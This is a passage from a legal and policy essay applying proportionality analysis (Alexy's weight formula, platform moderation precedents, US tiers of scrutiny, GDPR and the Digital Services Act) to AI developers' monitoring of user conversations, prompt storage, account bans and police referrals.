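He starts from a rule he calls the law of balancing: the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Judges can rate the damage as light, moderate or serious. They rate the importance of satisfying the competing principle on the same scale, by asking how badly it would suffer without the measure. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade. A total ban would have been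 a serious one. Since smoking is very dangerous, the Court found the case for warnings "obvious".

A second rule is that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. Alexy again uses three grades of certainty: reliable, plausible, and not evidently false.

To show how these judgments fit together, he gives them numbers. Light, moderate and serious become 1, 2 and 4. The grades of evidence become 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For a conflict between a user's right and safety, the formula is:

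$$\text{weight of the right} = \frac{I_{right} \times W_{right} \times R_{right}}{I_{safety} \times W_{safety} \times R_{safety}}$$

*I* is how much the measure intrudes on the right, or how important safety is, in this case. *W* is the abstract weight of each principle, meaning how much it matters apart from the case, and *R* is the reliability of the evidence on each side. The right prevails if the result is above 1, the measure stands if it is below 1, and a result of exactly 1 is a tie.

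Alexy designed this formula for constitutional courts, but one can apply it to an AI developer that wants to store prompts. Suppose privacy and safety have equal abstract weights, so that *W* cancels out. Storing everyone's prompts is a serious intrusion (4), and it is certain to happen (1). The threat is grave (4), but the evidence that storage would reduce it is only plausible (1/2). Privacy scores 4 and safety scores 2, so privacy prevails. If the developer stores only the prompts of flagged accounts, the intrusion might fall to moderate (2). Both sides would then score 2, a tie.

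| Measure and assumptions | Right | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log everyone; plausible evidence | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 2: the right prevails |
| Log flagged accounts; plausible evidence | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1: tie |
| Log everyone; reliable evidence | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1: tie |
| Log flagged accounts; evidence merely not evidently false | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2: the right prevails |
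| Log everyone, but rate the intrusion as moderate; plausible evidence | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1: tie |

The tie over flagged accounts has the same numbers as one of Alexy's examples. Germany's constitutional court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, although it called the legislature's factual assumptions no more than "maintainable". Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the ban as a moderate interference with liberty at most, because with evidence worth 1/2, even a serious danger to public health scores only 2. The evidence was about whether the ban was needed to avert the danger. A developer would likewise have to rate its evidence that storing prompts prevents attacks, and proof that attackers exist would not be enough.

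Small changes in the ratings alter the outcome, as the last row of the table shows. A developer that stores prompts briefly and restricts access to them would surely call the intrusion moderate or even light. It could also dispute the equal abstract weights, because Alexy ranks the right to life above the general freedom of action, and a bioweapon threatens lives. If safety had an abstract weight of 2 and privacy 1, logging everyone would also produce a tie.

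The rating for flagged accounts is debatable in the other direction. Each flagged user loses as much privacy as before, and the intrusion is only milder in the sense that it reaches fewer people. Selective storage may also miss attacks that are spread across many requests. (The court rulings on data retention bear on this choice.)

Versions of the proportionality test differ on what happens when a measure's gain and its interference with rights weigh equally. In Alexy's version, balancing doesn't settle the question, so the legislature may choose. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* states more exactly that a measure is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the gain. Under that rule, a developer facing a tie may choose whether to log flagged accounts. The Canadian test, as the Justice Department describes it, requires the benefits to outweigh the harm, so the developer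 could not log them. Alexy's version gives the choice to elected legislators, and companies are not elected, which is a reason to prefer the Canadian rule for them.

Other legal theorists accept Alexy's two rules but not his formula. David Duarte's article *Una vez más* objects that the rules only limit a decision-maker's discretion, whereas the formula makes them look like instructions about which side to prefer. Duarte proposed a replacement formula, but Sampaio's *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* (2026) finds serious conceptual difficulties in it too.

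Alexy says the formula's real premises are judgments about intrusion, importance and reliability, rather than the numbers. He adds that finer scales soon become meaningless, since nobody could say what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference is. It is also unclear how such a coarse scale should handle extreme harms. The formula can still show where two people disagree. If a developer and a privacy advocate both filled in the table, they might find that they agreed about the threat and differed only over whether 30 days of storage is a serious intrusion.

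### How the test reached private platforms

Social media companies adopted proportionality well before anyone asked AI developers to. According to Douek, the early American platforms sorted posts into permitted and forbidden categories and otherwise left speech alone, rather than weighing interests, partly because their lawyers asked who they were to judge. But the platforms kept adding exceptions. Facebook's ban on female nipples, for example, came to exempt breastfeeding, childbirth, health-related images and acts of protest. The companies also faced growing pressure over harassment and violence, and most of their users lived in countries where courts already used proportionality. By 2019 Facebook said openly that it limited speech to protect authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity.

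Douek sees three advantages in admitting that platforms balance interests. It acknowledges the interests of people other than the speaker. It brings value judgments into the open, where others can criticise them. It also encourages companies to look for remedies between leaving a post up and taking it down, such as warning labels or reduced distribution. The last point also applies to AI, although a developer's remedies differ because a private conversation has no audience to reduce.

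The other half of Douek's argument is about probability. Any rule that a company enforces on millions of people will produce mistakes, so the company has to decide how many to accept and of which kind. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Its software then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Examples of both errors were easy to find but proved little about the rule, because judging it required knowing how common each error was and whether catching more scammers was worth blocking more volunteers.

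Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, faced the same choice when it offered its customers a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. The tool compares uploads with known images, and somebody has to decide how close a match must be. Requiring a closer match reduces false alarms, which use up investigators' time, but misses more abuse. Cloudflare let each customer choose a setting and explained the trade-off publicly. Few would dispute the tool's aim, but false alarms still harmed victims as well as innocent users.

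A classifier for dangerous biology also has this kind of threshold. Anthropic moved its classifier's threshold when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. Under Douek's approach, the company should publish how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks and how many dangerous ones the company now expects it to miss, and explain why it prefers that balance. Wrongly blocking one virologist would not show that the threshold was unreasonable, but the virologist should still have a way to get the block lifted.

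The Oversight Board applies the Covenant's three-part test to Meta case by case. One opinion concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word whose meanings include "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word about people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board accepted that preventing terrorist violence was a legitimate aim, but found that removing posts solely because of the word was neither necessary nor proportionate. Anthropic's original biology filter on Fable 5 resembled this policy because it relied more on the subject than on the user's purpose. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta could read a post in context before acting, whereas a model has to answer within seconds.

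The Board also thinks a company should test its measures both against the overall risk and in a sample of individual cases from different contexts, because a rule can be proportionate to the overall risk and still produce indefensible results. If the results are often disproportionate, that counts against the rule. In an earlier case, after software removed a breast cancer post as nudity, the Board asked Meta to audit a representative sample of its automated removals. An AI developer could do the same with bans to find out whether its biology rule mostly catches people like the laboratory's staff, without having to hold a hearing on every flag, which would be impossible.

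### Whether rights and safety can be compared

Many critics object that balancing compares things with no common measure. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia likened it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that talk of weighing makes moral questions look like technical ones. The objection has some force against AI developers, because they have no unit for calculating how much of a laboratory's unpublished research a stranger may read in exchange for a slightly smaller chance of an epidemic.

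Alexy replies that judges compare the two things indirectly, by how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, and that a rough scale is enough for this. He gives the example of a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court had awarded the officer damages, which the constitutional court considered a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult was at most a moderate injury, because it belonged to a series of silly jokes about what people were "born" as. Damages for it were therefore disproportionate. The court found the second insult humiliating, so the damages for it could stand. People can easily follow and argue with this reasoning even though humiliation can't be measured in units.

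This seems a good answer for the clear cases. *On Apples and Oranges* distinguishes a moderate thesis about the rationality of balancing from radical scepticism and radical optimism, and the moderate position is the easiest to defend. But Alexy's reply relies on a shared constitution, and a developer and its users share only a contract that the developer wrote. Douek similarly argues that, for platforms, proportionality doesn't determine which interests should be weighed, and that a company has commercial interests that the drafters of bills of rights never had to rank.

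The Oversight Board fills the gap with human rights law. It concedes that this law mainly binds states, but points out that Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have publicly committed to UN principles under which companies should respect human rights. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, so the Covenant offers at least these two developers a common point of view that they have already said they accept.

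Much of the test does not require comparing rights with safety. Alexy explains that the suitability and necessity stages only rule out waste. If verifying the laboratory would protect the public as well as banning it, verification leaves the laboratory better off and nobody worse off. A reviewer can see this without deciding how much privacy is worth. The argument works only if the milder measure is equally effective. If verification would stop nearly as many attackers as a ban, the reviewer has to weigh whether the difference matters. Canadian courts do this kind of weighing when they ask whether an alternative would achieve the aim in a "real and substantial manner" rather than to exactly the same degree.

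### Unpredictable results

Users cannot tell from a proportionality test which questions will get their accounts closed. Even the Oversight Board's members, who apply the same test to the same facts, often disagree. When the Board considered a post showing people in blackface, a majority thought removal was necessary because such caricatures do harm as they accumulate, while a minority saw too little evidence linking that post to any harm. In a case about a video of a sexual assault in India, most members thought a warning screen and an age limit would protect the victim well enough, but the rest wanted the video removed.

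Douek concedes that balancing is less predictable but thinks critics overrate the certainty of fixed categories. Facebook's hate speech rules once protected white men but not Black children, because sex and race were protected categories and childhood was not. Moderators could apply that rule consistently, but the result was absurd. Douek also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who expects the two approaches to converge, since rules acquire exceptions and open-ended tests gradually become rules.

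An AI developer can use proportionality to decide what its fixed rules should be, so its choice between the two is less stark than this debate suggests. A rule such as "Verify your institution before asking how viruses evade immunity" is as predictable as a rule can be, and a reviewer could still test its proportionality by asking whether it is necessary and how it affects a student with no institution. Predictability would suffer only where the developer departed from the rule.

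### Who sets the weights

The most worrying objection is that whoever assigns the weights controls the result. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, raises it about judges, who decide which principles are at stake and how important each one is. Unlike judges, a developer rating its own safety measures has a financial interest in the result, and it could justify any measure by rating every threat "serious" and every intrusion "light".

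Something similar has happened on social media. The EU requires the largest platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, but doesn't define those words. Meta wrote its own definition, part of which resembles a court's test of whether a measure is adequate, necessary and not excessive. But Meta also calls a measure proportionate when the money and effort it takes are commensurate with the risk. That is sensible for budgeting, but it ignores how the measure affects the people it restricts.

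Meta was unusual in offering a definition. The Oversight Board reviewed the platforms' risk assessments and the accompanying audits, and found that both platforms and auditors struggled to show why measures were proportionate. Many platforms just ticked off the sample measures listed in the law. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had followed a process, and seldom whether its conclusion was right. They were more comfortable with effectiveness, which they could measure, for instance by how many people had seen forbidden posts. A low figure may show that a platform removes bad posts efficiently, but it doesn't show how many good posts were removed with them.

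Defenders of proportionality say the test makes decision-makers disclose their reasons and evidence. The Board's findings suggest this claim is too optimistic when a company applies the test to itself and its auditor mainly checks paperwork. The claim is more convincing when an independent body can reject a poor justification, as the Board did over the COVID-19 post. Douek defends balancing only on "limited and pragmatic" grounds. Weighing interests in public at least lets others find a platform's mistakes.

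In 2020, Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". BuzzFeed News then reported that users had complained about the militia's event 455 times, about two-thirds of all the complaints about events that day. That single figure suggested that the system was broken, rather than that Facebook had made an understandable mistake with one page. Users could report the event because they could see it, but outsiders can't see private conversations with an AI model, so they depend even more on what the company chooses to disclose.

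## The case for scrutiny that rises with the intrusion

An automated scan takes a fraction of a second, while a police report can lead to an arrest, so a single standard would probably suit one of them badly. Under rational-basis review, a developer could report users to the police too easily, and under a full proportionality test, it would have to defend every scan. The obvious compromise is to require stronger reasons for more intrusive measures. American courts already do something like this, although judges disagree about how many levels of scrutiny there are.

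### A group home in Cleburne

In 1980 Jan Hannah bought a house in Cleburne, Texas, to lease as a group home for thirteen people with intellectual disabilities. The city classed it as a "hospital for the feeble-minded", required a special permit and then refused to grant one. An appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the home. In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that rational-basis review was the right test but still ruled against the city.

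The Court asked whether each of the city's reasons also applied to buildings that needed no permit. The city worried that the house stood on a flood plain, but it would have allowed a nursing home on the same site. It thought thirteen residents were too many, but it would have accepted thirteen members of a fraternity. It feared that pupils at the school across the street would harass the residents, although about 30 pupils there had intellectual disabilities themselves. The Court rejected the neighbours' unsupported fears as a justification and concluded that the permit requirement rested on "irrational prejudice".

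Under *Beach*, the judges could have thought of a better reason for the city. Winkler writes in the encyclopedia entry *Cleburne (City of) v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* that commentators call the stricter version "rational basis with bite". Winkler counts the case among only a handful in which the Court struck down a law under this test.

The Court's method would be easy to apply to an account ban. Suppose the developer closed the vaccine laboratory's account but took no action against a university that had asked the same questions. The developer would have to identify a relevant difference between them, for example that the university had already proved its identity. It could do this from its own records, without determining how likely an epidemic is.

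Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the decision, doubted that the Court had three distinct tests. He saw "a continuum of judgmental responses", with rational-basis review at one end and strict scrutiny at the other.

### Proof of age

In *Paxton*, the dispute over age checks on pornographic websites, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why it chose intermediate scrutiny, which it described as "deferential but not toothless". Texas argued for rational-basis review, but conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age. The majority replied that rational-basis review could not strike down a rule like that, which would use a legitimate aim to obstruct lawful reading. Strict scrutiny would strike it down, along with almost every other rule. In free speech cases, the Court had only once held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and survived.

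The majority chose this test by looking at what kind of speech the law affected and how heavily. It reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them was incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the burden was heavier. She argued that sending identification to a pornographic website differs from showing a card at the door of a club, because the website's operator might sell the information, lose it to hackers or receive a subpoena for it.

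Kagan's concern applies at least as strongly to identity checks on AI services, since people discuss far more than pornography with chatbots. Thayer (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, an article for the America First Policy Institute. The article predicts that laws requiring age checks on all chatbots would face intermediate scrutiny and probably survive it. Thayer argues that users have little reason to fear ostracism when they are only talking to a robot. But a developer's employees can read some of those conversations, and the police may receive a few.

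### Jackson's case for proportionality in the United States

The constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson would add some proportionality to the American system without replacing its tests. In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), she points out that American judges already use the principle in some areas, such as limiting excessive fines and punitive damages.

Jackson gives the example of *R. v. Aucoin* (2012), a Canadian case about a traffic stop. A police officer detained a driver in a patrol car over two minor infractions, patted the driver down and found cocaine. The Supreme Court of Canada held that such minor infractions did not make it reasonably necessary to detain the driver in the car. The officer could, for example, have waited for colleagues who were close by. A majority still let prosecutors use the cocaine as evidence. Similarly, a suspicion strong enough to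 justify having an employee read an AI user's conversation may be too weak to justify banning the user.

Jackson also discusses the one law that survived strict scrutiny in a free speech case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American organisations wanted to teach government-designated terrorist groups, such as the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to pursue claims under international law. The federal statute prohibited this as material support. The Court accepted Congress's finding that any contribution to such a group helps it commit violence. Jackson objects that the Court never explained how a lesson in international law frees up resources for violence in the way that money does.

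Jackson thinks judges can defer to the government about the size of a security risk and still decide for themselves whether reducing it justifies the harm to speech. The same division of labour seems sensible for AI. An outside reviewer could accept everything a developer says about how bioterrorists disguise their questions and still conclude that banning laboratories over two conversations does too little good to justify the harm.

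Jackson does not want proportionality everywhere. Free speech benefits from firm presumptions, and Jackson notes that the American constitution gives the test less textual support than Canada's does. Jamal Greene has since argued that American courts should adopt the test openly. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* replies that proportionality may not be the best choice for the United States.

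### A ladder for AI developers

The ladder below is an illustration of how a developer might grade its own measures. No court or company uses it.

| Measure | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Automated scanning | A plausible reason, which must also be the real one |
| Storing conversations | Documented evidence that storage helps to catch misuse, and a time limit |
| Reading by an employee | Specific grounds for suspecting this account |
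| Account ban | Facts that make a serious violation likely, notice of the reasons, and an appeal |
| Police referral | Strong evidence of a grave and imminent danger that nothing milder would avert |

The scan of the laboratory's conversations would pass easily. Someone who wanted to spread a livestock disease might well ask how to grow the virus, so screening for such questions makes sense even if it has never caught anyone. This rung is still a little stricter than *Beach* because the developer's stated reason must be its real one. A developer would fail if it said it was looking for bioweapons but was actually looking for customers who planned to switch to a competitor.

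To justify storing the conversations, the developer would need records of past misuse, such as cases in which attackers had spread a dangerous request over several weeks. Those records should also determine the time limit. If storage had exposed nearly all such attacks within ten days, the developer would struggle to defend keeping the laboratory's research for thirty days.

The hardest decision is whether an employee may read the two flagged conversations. Every laboratory that works on viral vaccines grows viruses, so the question about cell culture is weak grounds for suspicion. The question about mutations that defeat older vaccines is somewhat stronger grounds. Together, the two questions probably justify reading both conversations, but they would not justify browsing through the laboratory's grant applications.

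The ban would fail this standard. The two conversations are as consistent with a vaccine project as with an attack, so they do not make a serious violation likely. The developer also gave the laboratory no reasons for the ban. The ladder has no separate rung for a short suspension while the laboratory proves its identity.

The developer would be far from justified in filing a police report, since it has no sign that anyone plans to release a virus and has not even checked who its customer is. If an employee had found a message naming a farm and a date, the developer could go straight to the police. More intrusive measures require better reasons, but a developer does not have to try every milder measure first.

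American law already has a rough threshold for the most intrusive step, disclosing a user's communications. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a provider may do this in an emergency if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury, as de Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The exception might not cover a virus that infects only cattle, because the danger must be to a person.

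### If the government required monitoring

The commentary mainly concerns a further step, in which the government would require AI companies to monitor users or report misuse. One of two American precedents requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they detect to a national clearinghouse. They do not have to search for it, which is partly why appeals courts have upheld the duty. However, the duty may discourage companies from searching, because they must report whatever they find.

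The other precedent is banking, where a 1970 law requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, noting that the government could not see the records without legal process and that the rules covered specific kinds of transaction.

de Mello Barreto doubts that the banking safeguards would be enough, because conversations with an AI model can reveal intimate thoughts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to mobile phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person. Courts that applied the same reasoning to AI conversations might object to blanket monitoring.

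The commentary therefore suggests further limits. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and they would have to delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of something else. Independent boards would watch for monitoring that spread beyond its purpose, and users could sue over improper access.

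Several of these limits would stop officials from using a lenient standard to get around a strict one. Without the restriction on police use, a scan that the developer justified by the danger of bioweapons could lead to a prosecution for tax fraud, which would never have justified the scan. But the restriction would also require the police to ignore evidence of serious but non-catastrophic crimes. The commentary concedes that such extensive safeguards may prove unnecessary. A developer that monitors voluntarily could still adopt some of them, starting with a fixed list of what it scans for and a deletion date.

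### Monitoring that developers may owe to users

In the argument so far, monitoring is a burden that users bear for other people's safety. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers can also owe monitoring to the users themselves. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's important interests and must therefore meet unusually high standards. Lange thinks this describes the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months. The developer designs the assistant to appear to act in the user's interest, and the user cannot check whether it does.

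Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of care includes an "obligation to know". Someone prone to delusions may lose touch with reality over weeks of talking to a chatbot that confirms their false beliefs. The user is unlikely to notice this in any single exchange, but the developer could find the pattern in data from many users. On Lange's account, a developer that could look for such patterns and doesn't breaches this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

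The duty covers only reasonable monitoring, and Lange would not let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. Independent reviewers would examine the developer's monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish their findings.

This is a better argument for studying patterns across many users than for reading one person's conversations. To help a particular user, however, the developer eventually has to find out who needs help. Lange acknowledges that closer observation also gives the developer more power over the user, and does not resolve the conflict with privacy. The paper usefully adds that a developer may limit what it can see in order to protect privacy, but not in order to avoid learning about harm. Since both motives could lead to the same design, the developer would have to document its reasons.

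The fiduciary argument does little to justify what happened to the laboratory. Lange addresses people who use an assistant voluntarily and leaves workplace use to future research. The developer was also trying to protect cattle and the public from the laboratory, which is a legitimate purpose but not a service to the customer. If the developer had stored the conversations on the grounds that it was looking after its users, it would need a separate justification for using those conversations to close an account.

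### Who chooses the rung

Critics of graded tests say that the choice of the level of scrutiny often decides the case, as it did in *Paxton*. A commentary on the ruling from the think tank AEI calls that choice crucial. In 2004 the Supreme Court found that a federal law protecting minors from explicit material online was probably unconstitutional. The Court applied a stricter test to that law than to the Texas age-verification law in *Paxton*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Justice Kagan called the two laws nearly identical and accused the majority of choosing the test that would give the result it wanted. The majority answered that the earlier law had operated as a ban, whereas the Texas law only required proof of age.

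A developer that graded its own measures would face the same temptation. It could call an indefinite ban a "suspension", or describe an employee's reading of private conversations as quality control. Some measures also fall between levels, such as Anthropic's switch to a weaker model, which affects a virologist far more than a casual user. Stevens's continuum is probably more accurate. A developer could limit these problems by grading each measure by its effect on the user, whatever the company calls it, and by giving disputed cases to someone outside the team that imposed the measure.

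### Scans that add up

Scrutiny that rises with the intrusion can also miss the combined effect of many small intrusions. Suppose a service screens 100 million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000. No single scan does noticeable harm, but the service would queue 10,000 harmless conversations for human review every day. The digital rights group EFF similarly argues that when online platforms scale up automated moderation, they also extend any monitoring and reporting duties attached to it.

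Over several years, the scans also cover nearly everything a person has asked. If each new classifier needs only a plausible reason, a developer could add one for fraud, another for harassment and another for copyright without defending the whole collection. The lenient standard therefore works for an individual scan, but for the scanning programme as a whole the developer should have to show something closer to the documented evidence required for storage, including how often its classifiers are wrong.

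Defenders of tiers can reply that a tiered system is predictable and takes little work to apply. In *Cleburne*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that legislators who had to justify every measure under a demanding test might not act at all. It preferred to ask whether a type of decision is generally valid before looking at the particular case. An AI company that had to write a full proportionality analysis for every flag might instead block all questions about viruses, which would be worse for the laboratory. With fixed tiers, an employee knows what grounds to record before opening a conversation, and a customer knows that a ban must come with reasons.

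These savings matter most for the less intrusive measures, where software makes an enormous number of decisions. Police reports and bans for suspected bioterrorism are presumably rare enough for a developer to examine each one on its facts. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, as in *Korematsu*, the Court named a strict test and then largely took the government's word about the danger, which is a reason for developers to examine the facts in each case.

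## Whether a private developer owes users a justification, and who would judge it

These standards help the vaccine laboratory only if it can make the developer follow one. In the United States, it mostly can't. European law gives the laboratory several claims, though it is unclear how many of them apply to a chatbot.

### What the contract leaves out

Under the state action doctrine, the US Constitution restrains only the government, with few exceptions. A customer banned by an AI developer can rely on the contract, but the developer wrote it, and such contracts typically let the developer close an account it believes has broken its usage policy. The laboratory could argue that it broke no rule or that the developer acted in bad faith, but it would struggle to argue that a ban was out of proportion to two conversations.

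The best-known exception is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, and the authorities prosecuted a Jehovah's Witness for handing out literature on a pavement there against the company's wishes. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the company was running a town like any other. The Court has since kept the exception narrow. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private organisation running public-access television channels was not a state actor, because hosting other people's speech has never been something only governments do.

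Businesses are generally free to choose their customers. Civil rights laws forbid refusing service for some reasons, such as race and religion, and common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve everyone without unjust discrimination. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that legislators could treat social media companies as common carriers when they host users' posts, but not when they recommend posts. The analogy is weaker for AI developers, because their systems write replies to users rather than only carrying messages between them.

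Besides the fact that a company cannot imprison anyone, there is a serious moral argument for leaving the matter to the contract. A developer sells a tool, and few people think a hardware shop must prove its case before refusing to sell fertiliser to a customer who makes the staff uneasy. But this argument supports refusals better than monitoring, because the shop doesn't keep a record of everything its customers have asked.

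Developers may have constitutional rights of their own. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from suppressing conservative opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, much as a newspaper does, and that a state may not override those choices to get a balance of opinion it prefers. The Court did not finally decide either case. It sent both back because the lower courts had focused on feeds like Facebook's and neglected other functions, such as private messaging.

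Both laws also required platforms to explain their removals to the users affected. One appeals court had blocked Florida's requirement because it thought the burden of explaining millions of decisions would discourage moderation, while another had upheld the Texas one. The Supreme Court said only that judges must ask whether such a duty unduly burdens the platform's expression. It is therefore unclear whether an American legislature could make AI developers give reasons for bans.

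Courts also have not settled how far *Moody* protects AI models. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still expressing a human choice. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. If editorial rights do apply, they fit some measures much better than others. Deciding how a model answers questions about viruses is something like editing, but storing a customer's questions for a month or reporting the customer to the police is not.

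### Rights between private parties

Most European legal systems recognise horizontal effect, which means that fundamental rights also count in disputes between private parties. The effect is usually indirect, in that a judge must consider both sides' rights when interpreting a contract or statute.

In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to a dispute much like one over an account ban. Police had detained a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter after a scuffle between fans in Duisburg in 2006. Prosecutors dropped the case, but the Duisburg club banned the boy from football grounds across Germany for about two years. The court held that those who open an event to the general public may not exclude people arbitrarily if exclusion seriously affects their ability to take part in social life. The organiser must have a factual reason, make reasonable efforts to establish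 what happened, normally hear the person first, and give its reasons on request. The court still upheld the ban, because the boy had been with a violent group and the club could reasonably fear more trouble.

This test is fairly moderate. Under it, two worrying conversations might be enough to justify an AI developer's suspicion, since the club did not have to prove that the boy had hit anyone. But the developer did not hear from the laboratory or tell it anything. A court would first have to agree that an AI service matters as much to a laboratory's work as football does to a supporter's social life, which shouldn't be difficult.

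Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. It held that Facebook may forbid lawful speech, but that its terms must promise to tell users about removals. The terms must also promise that Facebook will normally warn users before it suspends an account, give the reason and consider their reply. A prior warning is more suitable for an offensive post than for a suspected attempt to build a bioweapon, when an AI developer would have good grounds to consider the user's reply only after suspending the account.

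### Data protection

For monitoring, the closest thing to a proportionality test already in force is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 6(1)(f) gives a company a legal ground to handle personal data if this is necessary for a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's, and the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned do not override that interest. The company must therefore identify the interest, show that it needs the data, weigh the interest against the person's, and be able to demonstrate that it did all this properly. If someone objects because of their particular situation, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

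Preventing bioweapons is clearly a legitimate interest. A developer relying on it would next have to ask whether it could scan conversations without storing them, or store only the flagged ones. In the final weighing, it would have to consider whether users could reasonably expect an employee to read what they typed. These steps are much like filling in Alexy's formula without the numbers, and they show that the test is workable for both private companies and legislatures.

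The EU's Court of Justice limited the use of legitimate interest as a ground for collecting data in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police detect and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. The company would instead need to be under a legal obligation to collect the data. An AI developer could reply that preventing its own product from causing deaths is related to its business.

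The GDPR would help the laboratory less than a private user. It protects living people, so the scientists could invoke it for their personal data, but the laboratory could not for its vaccine research. It also regulates the use of data more than access to services. The main exception is Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract, the person can contest it and demand that a human review it.

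### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with bans directly. It adds duties depending on the type of service, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). Article 14(4) requires every "intermediary service", a category that includes companies that transmit or store information for their users, to enforce its terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Before the DSA, EU law placed almost no explicit duty of this kind on platforms, according to *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation*.

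Article 17 adds a duty for hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If they close an account because of information the user provided, they must state the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, any use of automation and how the user can seek redress.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A platform must let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not let software alone decide the complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified body independent of both sides. The platform must deal with that body in good faith, but does not have to accept its decision. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

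Unlike the GDPR, the DSA protects organisations as well as people. If all four articles applied, the laboratory would learn the developer's reasons for acting against it and could give its side to someone outside the company. But a chatbot fits none of these categories neatly. It stores conversations, as a hosting service does, but it also writes half of each one and does not normally publish them.

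In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview covering May to December 2025, Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA but does not list them. For the services it considers covered, it describes blocking illegal web addresses, partly through an outside search provider, and acting against accounts that break its rules. A European customer who lost an account over a biology question could not tell from this overview whether Anthropic thinks it owes them a statement of reasons.

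ChatGPT's position is slightly clearer. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. Providers of other assistants that can search the web will be studying the decision closely, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon.

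However, most people use ChatGPT to chat, and it is still unsettled whether the DSA covers that function in its own right. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a system related to search.

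From January 2027, the designation requires OpenAI to assess each year how its service affects privacy and free expression, including through its content moderation, and to pay for an independent audit. Violations could bring fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the designation does not clearly entitle a banned user to an outside appeal, because a search engine is not an online platform under the DSA and need not be a hosting service.

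### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies but are not legally binding. Under the Principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, look for harm they may be causing, and help put it right. They should make more effort where the harm is more severe.

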